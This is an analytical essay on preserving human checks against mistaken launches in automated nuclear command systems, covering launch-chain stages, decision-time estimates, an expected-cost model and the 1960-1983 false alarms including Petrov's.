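# Human Second Thoughts in Automated Nuclear Launch Systems

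## What a second-thought step is and where it could sit

A second-thought step is any point between a warning of nuclear attack and a launch at which a person can delay, check or refuse. Computers can read the sensors, judge whether missiles are coming, choose targets and send the firing order. A system that did all of this could retaliate within minutes, perhaps even after the attack had killed the country's leaders. The proposal is to keep a second-thought step in such a system, even though it would slow retaliation against a real attack and might prevent it.

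The idea has no single inventor. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, says that for four decades arms control scholars have consistently recommended keeping people involved, leaving room to verify, and protecting an interval after the alert.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to launch and give the order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) says that nuclear operations have used automation for decades, and that machine learning is likely to do a growing share of the work because it can sift intelligence data quickly. The United States is also replacing much of its ageing equipment, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize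 NC3* (2026) describes as long overdue. Engineers are therefore now choosing which jobs stay with people.

Those choices involve a tradeoff between two kinds of control. Specialists distinguish positive control, which ensures that the weapons work when the leader orders their use, from negative control, the features that, as an article in War on the Rocks puts it, inhibit use. A second-thought step is a form of negative control that depends on somebody's judgement. Anything that makes refusal easier also adds a point where a valid order can fail, and most of the disagreement about the proposal is about how much positive control a state should give up for negative control, or the reverse.

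How much time a person has depends first on policy. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles and before any has landed. Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have landed before deciding whether to retaliate. The difference matters most when there is a false alarm. A state that rides out attacks will discover the mistake when no warheads land, but one that launches on warning will start a war unless it discovers the mistake before firing.

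In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, points out that nuclear use comes at the end of a long process. The usual picture of one person and one button leaves this process out. Launch on warning compresses it into minutes, but in other cases it may run for days or weeks.

### The launch chain

The fast case is the hard one. The first link in the chain is the sensors. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars later detect the missiles as they climb over the horizon. Machines do practically all of this work because nobody could watch the raw signals. A person has nothing to refuse at this stage but can question whether the sensors are working.

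Next, a person or machine has to judge whether the signals mean an attack. A machine can compare the satellite's reading with the radar's, match the tracks against known missile types and attach a confidence figure to the result. An officer can hold the warning back or report it to superiors with doubts. The officer can also use knowledge that sensors don't provide, such as whether anyone has a reason to attack today or whether an attack of this size would make sense. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, worked at this stage.

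If the warning has not been dismissed, officers bring it to the leader. *When it comes to nukes and AI*, QOSHE's copy of a Vox article, says a missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States and one from a submarine might take less. By the time officers have detected the launch, confirmed it as an attack and briefed the president, the article says, two or three minutes at most might remain for the decision. Software could draft that briefing, but a leader with three minutes will mostly see what the summary contains. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also worry about the opposite failure, that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information while speeding up the escalation around them. People can still do a great deal to prevent a launch at this stage. An adviser can object, the leader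 can ask for a second reading of the data, and if a line is open, somebody can call the other side.

The next stage is the decision, which few people propose to hand to a machine outright. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes a more realistic use of AI that some advocates have in mind, in which algorithms would offer the leader a menu of nuclear and non-nuclear responses once officers have confirmed an attack. The leader could refuse every option. But the same publication warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and people under stress seem especially likely to do this. A leader who takes the first item on the list has formally approved a launch, but it is hard to tell how much thought went into the approval.

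The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning, Decision Support, and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) has separate headings for operator override and for reassessing data, so designers at least treat both as functions to build.

A second-thought step could sit in the transmission of the launch order. Machines encode the order, route it and check that it is genuine, and a fully automatic system could also generate it. The staff who prepare the message can question it or decline to send it, and a second message can cancel the first until a crew has acted. An attacker would also most like to cut communications at this stage. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible after the leadership had died.

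At the end of the launch chain, crews check the order and carry it out. Engineers could remove the crews by connecting the order directly to the missile. Where crews remain, refusing is technically simple because they only have to do nothing, but it may achieve little if another crew can fire the same missile.

The last link is flight, where the type of weapon determines whether a second thought is still possible. Early nuclear forces relied on crewed bombers, which were slow and which commanders could recall, as Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* recounts. A bomber has a crew, a radio and enough fuel to turn round, so the attack can be called off until the crew releases the weapon. During the Cold War, the US Air Force could therefore send bombers up on a warning and have them turn back at a set point unless they received a further order to go on.

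A ballistic missile cannot be called back after launch. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, and then the warheads coast on a path largely fixed by gravity, with no means of turning round or landing. The only remaining option would be to destroy the missile in flight by radio command. That is technically possible, and test ranges require a destruct charge on missiles in trials, but the United States leaves such charges off the missiles it keeps on alert. The usual objection is that an enemy who learned the signal could disarm the whole force in mid-air. A missile launch is therefore irreversible partly because of physics and partly because states fear enemy interference more than being unable to stop a mistaken launch. In practice, any second thought about launching a missile has to happen before ignition.

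### Approval, waiting and cancelling

A second-thought step can take three forms, and they behave very differently when something goes wrong.

A designer can require a person's approval before any launch, so nothing launches if that person is asleep, dead, confused or cut off. This protects well against a false alarm but poorly against decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts the communications needed to order retaliation.

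Another option is a fixed waiting period, during which the system could not launch for a set number of minutes after an alert, whatever the machine recommended or the leader wanted. This would also restrain a leader who is in a hurry, which an approval step cannot do because that leader is the one approving. The delay helps only if better information can arrive before it ends and someone is in a position to act on it. If the system fires automatically when the time runs out, the launch will go ahead unless someone stops it first.

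The third form is a power to cancel an order already given. The launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it. That person has to notice the error, be confident enough to act, and get a message through to the crews in time. The time available can be hours for bombers, but for missiles it ends at ignition and may be only as long as the crews take to authenticate the order.

Engineers use three terms for similar distinctions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. An approval step puts a human in the loop, and a power to cancel what a machine has ordered puts one on the loop. A waiting period can go with any of the three.

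The labels are also coarse, because each describes only one of the seven links in a launch. A state could keep a human in the loop at the decision while machines alone handle detection, assessment and the briefing. It could then truthfully say that a person decides, but that would not establish whether the person could have decided otherwise.

### Wiener on turning back

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he described how people ordinarily get what they want. They take a step, compare the result with what they expected, and adjust. The feedback passes through us, he wrote, so "we can turn back before it is too late". If the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its goal, we lose that chance and the possibilities for catastrophe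 grow. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-regulating car unless it had a handle he could use to take over when it headed for a tree.

Wiener worried that a machine would follow its instructions too literally. A machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory as the rules define it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless someone includes survival in the definition. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so whoever writes those rules is guessing. Wiener suspected that both superpowers were exploring the use of learning machines to decide when to launch. He offered no evidence and said only that he knew of nothing to contradict it, but his argument does not depend on the suspicion being true.

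Four years earlier, in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) conceded that people may always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but argued that this understanding can come long after the machine has finished. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work.

An off switch is not enough when a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, because, as Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand, because they send back no sense of where his limbs are.

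A second-thought step is real only if a person has time to notice that something is wrong, understand it, and make a refusal take effect before the launch becomes irreversible. Automation can cut the time needed for a refusal to take effect to almost nothing with a well-placed button, and it may help the person notice a problem sooner by flagging anomalies. But the problem takes longer to understand if the operator cannot follow the system's reasoning, and a faster system leaves less time to do so. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that present-day AI accelerates decision-making and improves strategic warning, but also brings new kinds of vulnerability and uncertainty. A human on the loop is the arrangement most likely to fail this test, because the launch goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.

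Wiener did not think that a safety device settled the matter either. Fail-safe engineering, which arranges for a machine to break down harmlessly, works against a danger that its designers have already understood. Against one they have not recognised he thought it of very little value. That is a reason to want a person in the chain, who may notice what no designer listed. It counts equally against treating the person as a guarantee, since people miss unfamiliar dangers too. (The book also has a remark on Adolf Eichmann and the wish to put responsibility elsewhere, which belongs to the moral argument.)

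*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) discusses Wiener alongside the critic Lewis Mumford, who had a similar concern. In 1964 Mumford wanted people to cut large technical systems back until they again permitted "human interventions". He argued that automation had removed a serious weakness of such systems, their dependence on people who resisted and sometimes disobeyed, and he thought that losing this weakness was the problem. A second-thought step has to give people information in time to correct a mistake, as Wiener wanted, and also the ability to disobey, as Mumford wanted, which a better display screen does not provide.

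### Time, communication, reassessment

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, makes a recent version of the argument from deterrence theory in "Salvific User Error: A Classical Take on AI and Nuclear Deterrence," published in the International Institute for Strategic Studies journal *Survival* (68.2, April-May 2026). According to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, Orlando draws on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, two founders of nuclear strategy, to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess, all of which he ties to human participation. The "user error" in his title refers to an operator departing from procedure because something seems wrong. On this view, doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, and a system that removed them as defects would be more dangerous.

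He takes the pressure to automate seriously. Neighbouring states such as India and Pakistan have less warning than the Cold War rivals had, and he thinks hypersonic weapons and radar evasion could cut the warning time to as little as three minutes. He also accepts that an attacker who suspects an automatic reply may be less likely to attack. He still concludes that AI may analyse data, support intelligence work and make systems more reliable, but must not decide on a launch.

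In RTVI, Orlando argues that AI copes badly with new situations, citing CAPTCHA puzzles and ChatGPT-4's failure to explain its own thinking. Those examples are quickly becoming outdated, and an argument for human judgement that depends on AI's flaws will weaken as AI improves. The points about time and communication are stronger, because even a flawless AI analyst that recommended launch in four seconds would leave two governments no chance to talk.

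His distinction between analysing and deciding is more fragile. It falls at the fourth link, and Wiener's patient with ataxia shows what can go wrong there. If machines have detected the attack, assessed it and written the briefing, the leader still has full power to refuse but may have no independent reason to do so. A second-thought step at the decision therefore seems to need an earlier one at the assessment, where a person can still compare the warning with something other than the machine's account of it.

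## How much delay costs and how much it buys

A second-thought step uses up some of the roughly thirty minutes available in an intercontinental attack. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Bruce Blair (2019) gives a schedule of those minutes for a strike by Russian intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Blair was a former US missile launch officer who became a disarmament specialist at Princeton, and his schedule leaves little room for anyone to be slow.

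| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
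| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

That leaves the president seven minutes. Two years earlier, Blair had estimated at most ten, according to The Japan Times (2017). Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives 18 to 28 minutes, but for the whole command system, including the president. NTI starts with thirty minutes and subtracts the time needed to launch, which is two minutes for an ICBM or twelve for a submarine missile.

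The estimates differ partly in how they account for the time spent checking the warning. Lewis subtracts the time needed to work out whether the warning is false before calculating how long the president has. Blair assumes the president deliberates while the radars are still picking up the incoming missiles. Estimates of the time needed after the decision vary too. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 report from the research institute RAND in which the missiles launched in response reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decides. Blair allows five minutes before the first missile leaves and ten before the last.

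The overlap in Blair's schedule matters for a second-thought step. According to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, US procedure requires two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, to confirm an attack before officers treat it as a viable threat. But Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, suggests that infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. The call could therefore come before any radar detects the missiles, and a president who decided at minute eleven might have only satellite data. The first few minutes of delay would allow time for a radar reading.

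The ICBMs are scheduled to leave between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads may land at minute 27. If the missiles leave at an even rate and those first warheads hit the silo fields, each extra minute of thought would mean losing about a fifth of the ICBMs in the planned launch. It would not mean losing any submarine missiles, which don't start to leave until minute 35 in any case. The bombers need eight to twelve hours.

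### Missiles from closer in

Public figures are scarcer for shorter flights. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for regional, hypersonic or submarine-launched missiles. The Pershing II, which NATO stationed in West Germany in the 1980s, is a better-documented case. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, puts its flight time to the Soviet Union at 12 minutes or less.

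A missile launched from a submarine 1,500 kilometres from its target would leave a similar margin. On the path that needs the least energy, a missile coasts for roughly √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance in metres and g is the acceleration of gravity. That is a little over nine minutes, plus about two minutes while the engines burn.

On Blair's schedule, the briefing ends at minute 10 and the first ICBM leaves five minutes after the decision. Even a president who decided instantly would launch the first missile at minute 15, three minutes after an incoming missile with a 12-minute flight time had landed. Officers could save some time if a crisis had already brought everyone onto the line, but a leader facing an attack from close range may have no time to decide. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast to go undetected until they hit.

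India and Pakistan are in this position permanently. Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 kilometres apart, and the same formula gives a coasting time of just over six minutes. Orlando's worst case for such neighbours was three minutes. Neither government could run anything like the American sequence of conference, briefing and authenticated order in that time. Either could instead ride out the attack, let officers in the field decide, or let a machine fire. People who want to automate the launch and people who want states to give up launch on warning both argue from this short warning time.

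### When launching now is worth it

Chambers and colleagues describe two ways for a president to get this wrong. One is to launch on a false warning. The other is to fail to launch in time when a launch would have achieved something important. A simple expected-cost rule weighs the two errors against each other. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, B what launching now saves over waiting, and C the cost of a mistaken launch. Launching now makes sense only if

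p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as requiring p to exceed C/(B + C). If C is 100 times B, p must be above about 99%. If C is ten times B, the threshold is 91%.

B is smaller than it looks, because launching doesn't stop the warheads already on their way, and the people under them die in either case. The benefit of launching is whatever the country could still achieve with missiles that the attack would have destroyed in their silos, and perhaps the ability to retaliate at all. C includes everyone the mistaken strike kills and the full retaliation of a country that had not attacked. A ratio of 100 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure B or C.

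The rule leaves out another benefit. Chambers and colleagues argue that the ability to launch promptly discourages Russia from attempting a disarming strike, because Russian planners can't count on destroying the ICBMs on the ground. If so, that benefit comes before any warning, so it is a reason for a state to build the capability but doesn't help a president decide at minute twelve whether to use it.

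### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that real attacks come at a rate of 0.001 a year, serious false alarms come at 0.1 a year, and the sensors detect 99% of real attacks. Real alarms then come at a rate of 0.00099 a year. An alarm is therefore real only about 1% of the time, even with excellent sensors, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

Each added check removes 95% of false alarms and passes 98% of real ones, so passing a check multiplies the odds that a warning is real by 0.98/0.05, or 19.6. The table gives p for three sets of assumptions.

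| Checks passed | Peacetime | Crisis | Peacetime, with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 95% | 16% |
| 2 | 79% | 99.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 99.99% | 27% |

In peacetime, three checks leave p just short of the 99% that the rule requires when C is 100 times B. They still reduce the rate of wars started by mistake from about once in ten years, for a state that launches on every alarm, to once in 80,000 years. But they also wrongly dismiss about 6% of real attacks, which the state would then have to answer after the warheads landed.

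If each check takes three minutes, the two or three minutes that Lewis allows would cover one at most, Blair's seven would cover two, and his earlier ten would cover three. Even three checks would not get a peacetime warning past the threshold. The published estimates disagree about whether there are three minutes or ten, but a president who followed the rule would wait under all of them.

If an attack was already likely before the alarm, the answer changes, and second thoughts can favour launching. In the crisis column, real attacks occur 0.1 times a year, as often as false alarms, so p starts near 50%. Two checks then raise it above the threshold, so six minutes of delay would turn an unjustified launch into a justified one. Chambers and colleagues also think that the danger of miscalculation is greater in the middle of a conflict, and that a massive US launch against no threat at all is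 extremely unlikely.

But a crisis also weakens the checks, including political context. In peacetime, the lack of a motive for an attack helps expose a false alarm, but in a crisis a motive exists even when the alarm is false. Borning expects officers in a tense period to be less ready to blame a computer, and points out that forces on alert may produce further errors. If serious false alarms became ten times as frequent in the crisis, p would start at 9% instead of 50%.

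The assumption that the checks are independent is even more important. Suppose half of the false alarms that get past the first check come from a fault that all the later checks share, such as a single satellite feed. Those alarms get through no matter how many checks follow. The last column of the table shows this case, in which p levels off at 27% and a mistaken war comes about once in 400 years rather than once in 80,000. Infrared and radar make a good pair because few things cause false alarms in both. But a fault downstream of the sensors can still produce a false alarm, as a failed chip in a communications computer did in 1980.

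Riding out an attack amounts to one more, nearly perfect check. It takes at most twenty minutes from the end of the president's briefing, and the loss from waiting is B.

### What makes waiting expensive

B depends on what a state would have left after waiting. Chambers and colleagues found no credible threat to US submarines on patrol in 2019, and bombers can leave their bases if the warning is long enough. Silo-based ICBMs can't move, so they create most of the pressure to use weapons before losing them. That pressure is weak if the attack is small, because hundreds of ICBMs would survive. It becomes strong only in a massive strike that looks likely to succeed, which Chambers and colleagues consider extremely unlikely. The United States has also reduced its ICBMs to one warhead each, so an attacker gains less by destroying one.

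Governments partly choose their own B. In 1983 the Reagan administration stopped looking for a safer way to base its new MX missile and proposed putting it in existing silos. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told senators that the missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack", but refused to say whether the country was moving towards launching under attack. Borning, who recounts the exchange, attributes the pressure to launch on warning to reliance on weapons at known, fixed locations. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its weapons on land and so had more to lose by waiting.

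AI could raise B even if it were not used in the launch system. Shanahan worries about AI that reliably finds submerged submarines and mobile launchers, since a state that expected to lose them would have more reason to strike early. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, think machine learning could in principle help find them, but caution that a disarming strike requires knowing their locations in real time. If B rose enough that C was three times B instead of 100 times, the threshold would drop to 75%, and two checks would be enough to justify a launch in the peacetime example.

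Fear of decapitation is a separate problem, because surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their use. A president who expected to die within minutes, or thought the communications were fragile, might feel pressure to launch even if every submarine were safe at sea. The United States has responded with a legal line of succession, airborne command posts and communications designed to survive an attack. Chambers and colleagues want these strengthened, and they think earlier warning is most useful for this problem, because a few more minutes might let the president escape.

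Experts disagree about how much the United States relies on prompt launch. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. In testimony that Borning quotes, Blair said the country was "operationally geared for launch on warning" because it had little confidence that it could absorb an attack first. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government can have a policy of waiting while its crews train to fire quickly. Chambers and colleagues still advise against giving up the option, because it could matter in extreme circumstances and because adversaries and allies would notice its absence.

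### Ordering now and firing later

A leader who fears decapitation mainly needs to get an order out before dying, so one proposal is to separate the order from the launch. The leader would choose a response and send it during the warning, but crews would carry it out only at a set later time, or after instruments had confirmed nuclear explosions. If nothing exploded, the order would lapse. According to Blair, a US launch order already contains a time of launch, so presumably that time could be set later. The United States also has satellite instruments that detect nuclear explosions, although Hays says their modernisation has lagged.

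This would remove much of the pressure from decapitation. It would not help missiles in silos, which are lost if they are still there when the warheads arrive. It suits submarines much better because they fire late anyway.

A delayed order could also go wrong in transmission. If the order needed a second message to take effect, an attack that cut communications would stop the retaliation, which is what the leader feared. If it took effect unless somebody cancelled it, a failed cancellation would turn a false alarm into a war. Requiring detected explosions instead would avoid both problems as long as the detectors and their links survived, but an accident or a single bomb of unknown origin might satisfy the condition. A system in which a machine checked the condition and launched by itself would amount to a dead hand, which some American writers have proposed building.

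The leader would also be choosing targets before knowing what had been hit. Chambers and colleagues want better assessment after an attack so that the response can fit the attack's effects and the attacker's intentions. An early order can't be fitted to either unless a survivor can amend it. Leaders might sign more readily if the order felt provisional. This is a guess about psychology, but believing that nothing will happen yet could easily make them decide less carefully.

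Richard Garwin, an American physicist and defence consultant, wanted to put the delay after the launch. In his scheme, as Borning describes it, the United States would respond to a massive attack by launching about fifty unarmed missiles, then arming them in flight by coded radio command. The United States would turn the system on only if its submarines had become vulnerable. The missiles would escape destruction in their silos, and a mistaken launch would carry no armed warheads and would not use up the whole ICBM force.

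The main objection to Garwin's plan is that the Soviet Union would have seen fifty missiles coming, could not have known they were unarmed, and might have fired back. With a delay on the ground, the other side need not see anything. Garwin's plan also relied on infrared satellites alone, without confirmation by radar. He calculated that stray radio signals were extremely unlikely to match a launch code by chance. Borning accepts the calculation but calls it misleading because it ignores everything else that can go wrong.

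### Whether automation gives the time back

Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time in a crisis, because machines process information and pass on orders quickly. Hays adds that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences among more people. If that is right, automating detection could leave time for a second-thought step before the launch decision.

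On Blair's schedule, instant analysis could save at most the three minutes between the first satellite detection and the warning teams' report. Officers spend the next five minutes reaching the president and the advisers. Better software can't bring the radar reading much forward either, because radars can't detect the missiles until they come into view. Chambers and colleagues conclude that even perfect detection would provide "only additional seconds or minutes", since the missiles' flight time sets the limit.

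More time could be saved after the decision, when five minutes pass before the first missile launches. If machines cut that to one minute, the president could have eleven minutes to decide instead of seven. But the staff who send the order and the crews who receive it would lose four of the five minutes in which they could notice a mistake.

Reducing false alarms may be worth more than gaining speed. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for odd readings that indicate a broken sensor. In the worked example, one more independent check improves the odds almost twentyfold. A program that rereads the same infrared data is not an independent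 check, however good it is. Software that looks for broken sensors seems the most promising, because it targets the shared faults that defeat the other checks. Agahi also cautions that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat.

Critics reply that armed forces may use the saved minutes to launch sooner. The commander of US Strategic Command told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop. That could give people more time to think, or it could just mean an earlier decision. Shanahan thinks the risks of much shorter decision timelines probably outweigh the benefits. Borning saw a similar problem in 1987, when growing amounts of data and tighter deadlines were already leaving people less time to check the computers' output.

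The early warning radars that the United States built around 1960 gave commanders about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that the radars also created a rudimentary ability to launch on warning. As early as 1959, Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the White House, saw that earlier detection could give the military time to ready its missiles and fire them before they were destroyed. Bombers can also use the warning to take off, and every weapon that escapes this way reduces what a country would lose by waiting. But a government that wants the extra minutes for second thoughts would have to reserve them, for instance with a fixed waiting period, because an earlier alarm also allows an earlier launch.

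## What the record of false alarms shows

The worked example assumed one serious false alarm every ten years. Around 1980 the United States was having them more often, although the rate depends on what counts as serious. In autumn 1980, two US senators published a count of false alarms in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which describes three levels of emergency call. In a Missile Display Conference, duty officers at four command posts discuss an unclear signal. A Threat Assessment Conference adds senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference brings in the president.

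In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. They held four Threat Assessment Conferences and no Missile Attack Conference. One of the four concerned real missiles that Soviet forces had fired in training, and another concerned a spent rocket falling out of orbit. The other two concerned the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Those two alarms and three from other years make up most of the history that people cite when they argue for a human check.

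### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 an early warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. According to Borning, the system gave a certainty of 99.9%. The radar had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should act. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent more pulses, so the echo can look like the echo of a later pulse from something much closer.

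In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, Henry Thompson, a computer scientist who later built an argument on this incident, says that the Canadian air marshal in command at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) set out to verify the warning and needed 15 to 20 minutes to show that it was false. If so, the check took all the warning time that these radars gave, and by then the absence of explosions would have been equally good evidence. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says people quickly understood that the report was false. Perhaps the officers doubted the warning early but took longer to prove it false.

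An automatic system set to launch at 99.9% certainty would have launched. A rule requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor would have prevented the launch, but the United States had no warning satellites in operation yet, so the system could never have launched under that rule.

### An attack written for practice, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed an all-out Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a pattern typical of a strike meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The pattern was realistic because it came from a simulated attack designed to look real. NORAD used the simulation to test its software, and the data had got into the live warning display.

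Software being tested had somehow passed its data to the regular display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Borning and the newspapers of the time blamed an operator's mistake with a test tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

Officers couldn't dismiss this attack as an odd pattern, so they had to check whether any sensor had detected it. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the check in a report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. By Brown's account, the officers judged the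 warning false in under six minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews did and that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The National Security Archive also gives a more worrying account of the timing, in which NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an "attack was underway". These accounts can't all be right. Brown was close to the events but had a reason to be reassuring. If the Archive's account is correct, people with working satellites and radars still reached the wrong conclusion, at least for a while.

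A machine that read only the display would have launched, but one that also checked the display against the sensors would have found the mismatch at least as fast as the officers did.

### The 46-cent chip, 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them a constant stream of messages. These had the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

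At about 2.25 in the morning, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to start their engines, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screen later showed 200 from submarines. Within minutes, according to Hart and Goldwater, every command post had decided that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and each command post was seeing a different attack.

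Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), a later reconstruction from declassified documents, gives a less favorable account of the human response. It reports that NORAD gave the all-clear after three minutes and judged the data false again at 2.40, but the Pentagon's duty officer still called a Threat Assessment Conference at 2.49. Two minutes later, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The episode lasted about 33 minutes, whereas Borning had put it at three minutes and twelve seconds.

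The senators thought the officer had called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous. He points out that the officers had checklists, none of which covered what to do when nobody trusted the machine.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. SAC's response looks like automation bias. Although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors, SAC again sent its crews to their bombers and kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the officers' conference had ended.

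An automatic launcher connected to SAC's display would have registered a 200-missile attack within eighteen seconds. A program that compared the display with the sensors would have had no reason even to start the engines. SAC's duty officers later received new instructions to make that comparison under most conditions before alerting the crews.

### Petrov and the clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Soviet early warning satellites. A siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. The computer reported one American missile, then four more.

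Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a probable explanation. The satellite on watch viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen to keep reflected sunlight out of its infrared sensors. But close to the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base could reflect sunlight into the sensors. The angle therefore greatly increased the glare that night. The explanation is partly a guess, but the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

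Sources disagree about what Petrov did. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". But in a 2015 interview published in The Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*, he said he told his commander that the system was giving false information. This account is more credible because Petrov himself gave it and historians who have worked on the Soviet warning system accept it. The claim that he stayed silent also makes little technical sense, since the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically and the General Staff seems to have phoned Petrov to ask for more information. If he had kept quiet, his superiors would still have had the alarm, just without his opinion of it.

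Stanislav Petrov put the odds that the alarm was false at 50/50. He thought the United States would begin a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. He also knew the equipment. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the system's programs, and says the system had entered service before it was fully ready. The ground radars hadn't confirmed a launch, but this was weak evidence at first because they could detect warheads only in about the second half of their flight.

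Petrov said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he had no time to think about whether he would be the one to start a world war, though later retellings often present the night as a moral struggle. His team was close to panic, and he had to decide whether the alarm was real.

Petrov could not have launched anything. His job was to assess the satellite data and pass on a warning. Above him were the command centres of the early warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only the top leadership could have ordered retaliation.

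Sources disagree about what those superiors would have done with a confirmed warning. The BBC says that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear response. Blair believed that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig thinks they would have waited. He argues that the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack first, and that a warning could at most have led to a preliminary command making the missiles ready to fire, with the missiles staying in their silos until instruments detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's account is more specific and probably the better guide, though nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have kept to the plan. If he is right, the policy of waiting did more than Petrov to prevent a nuclear war.

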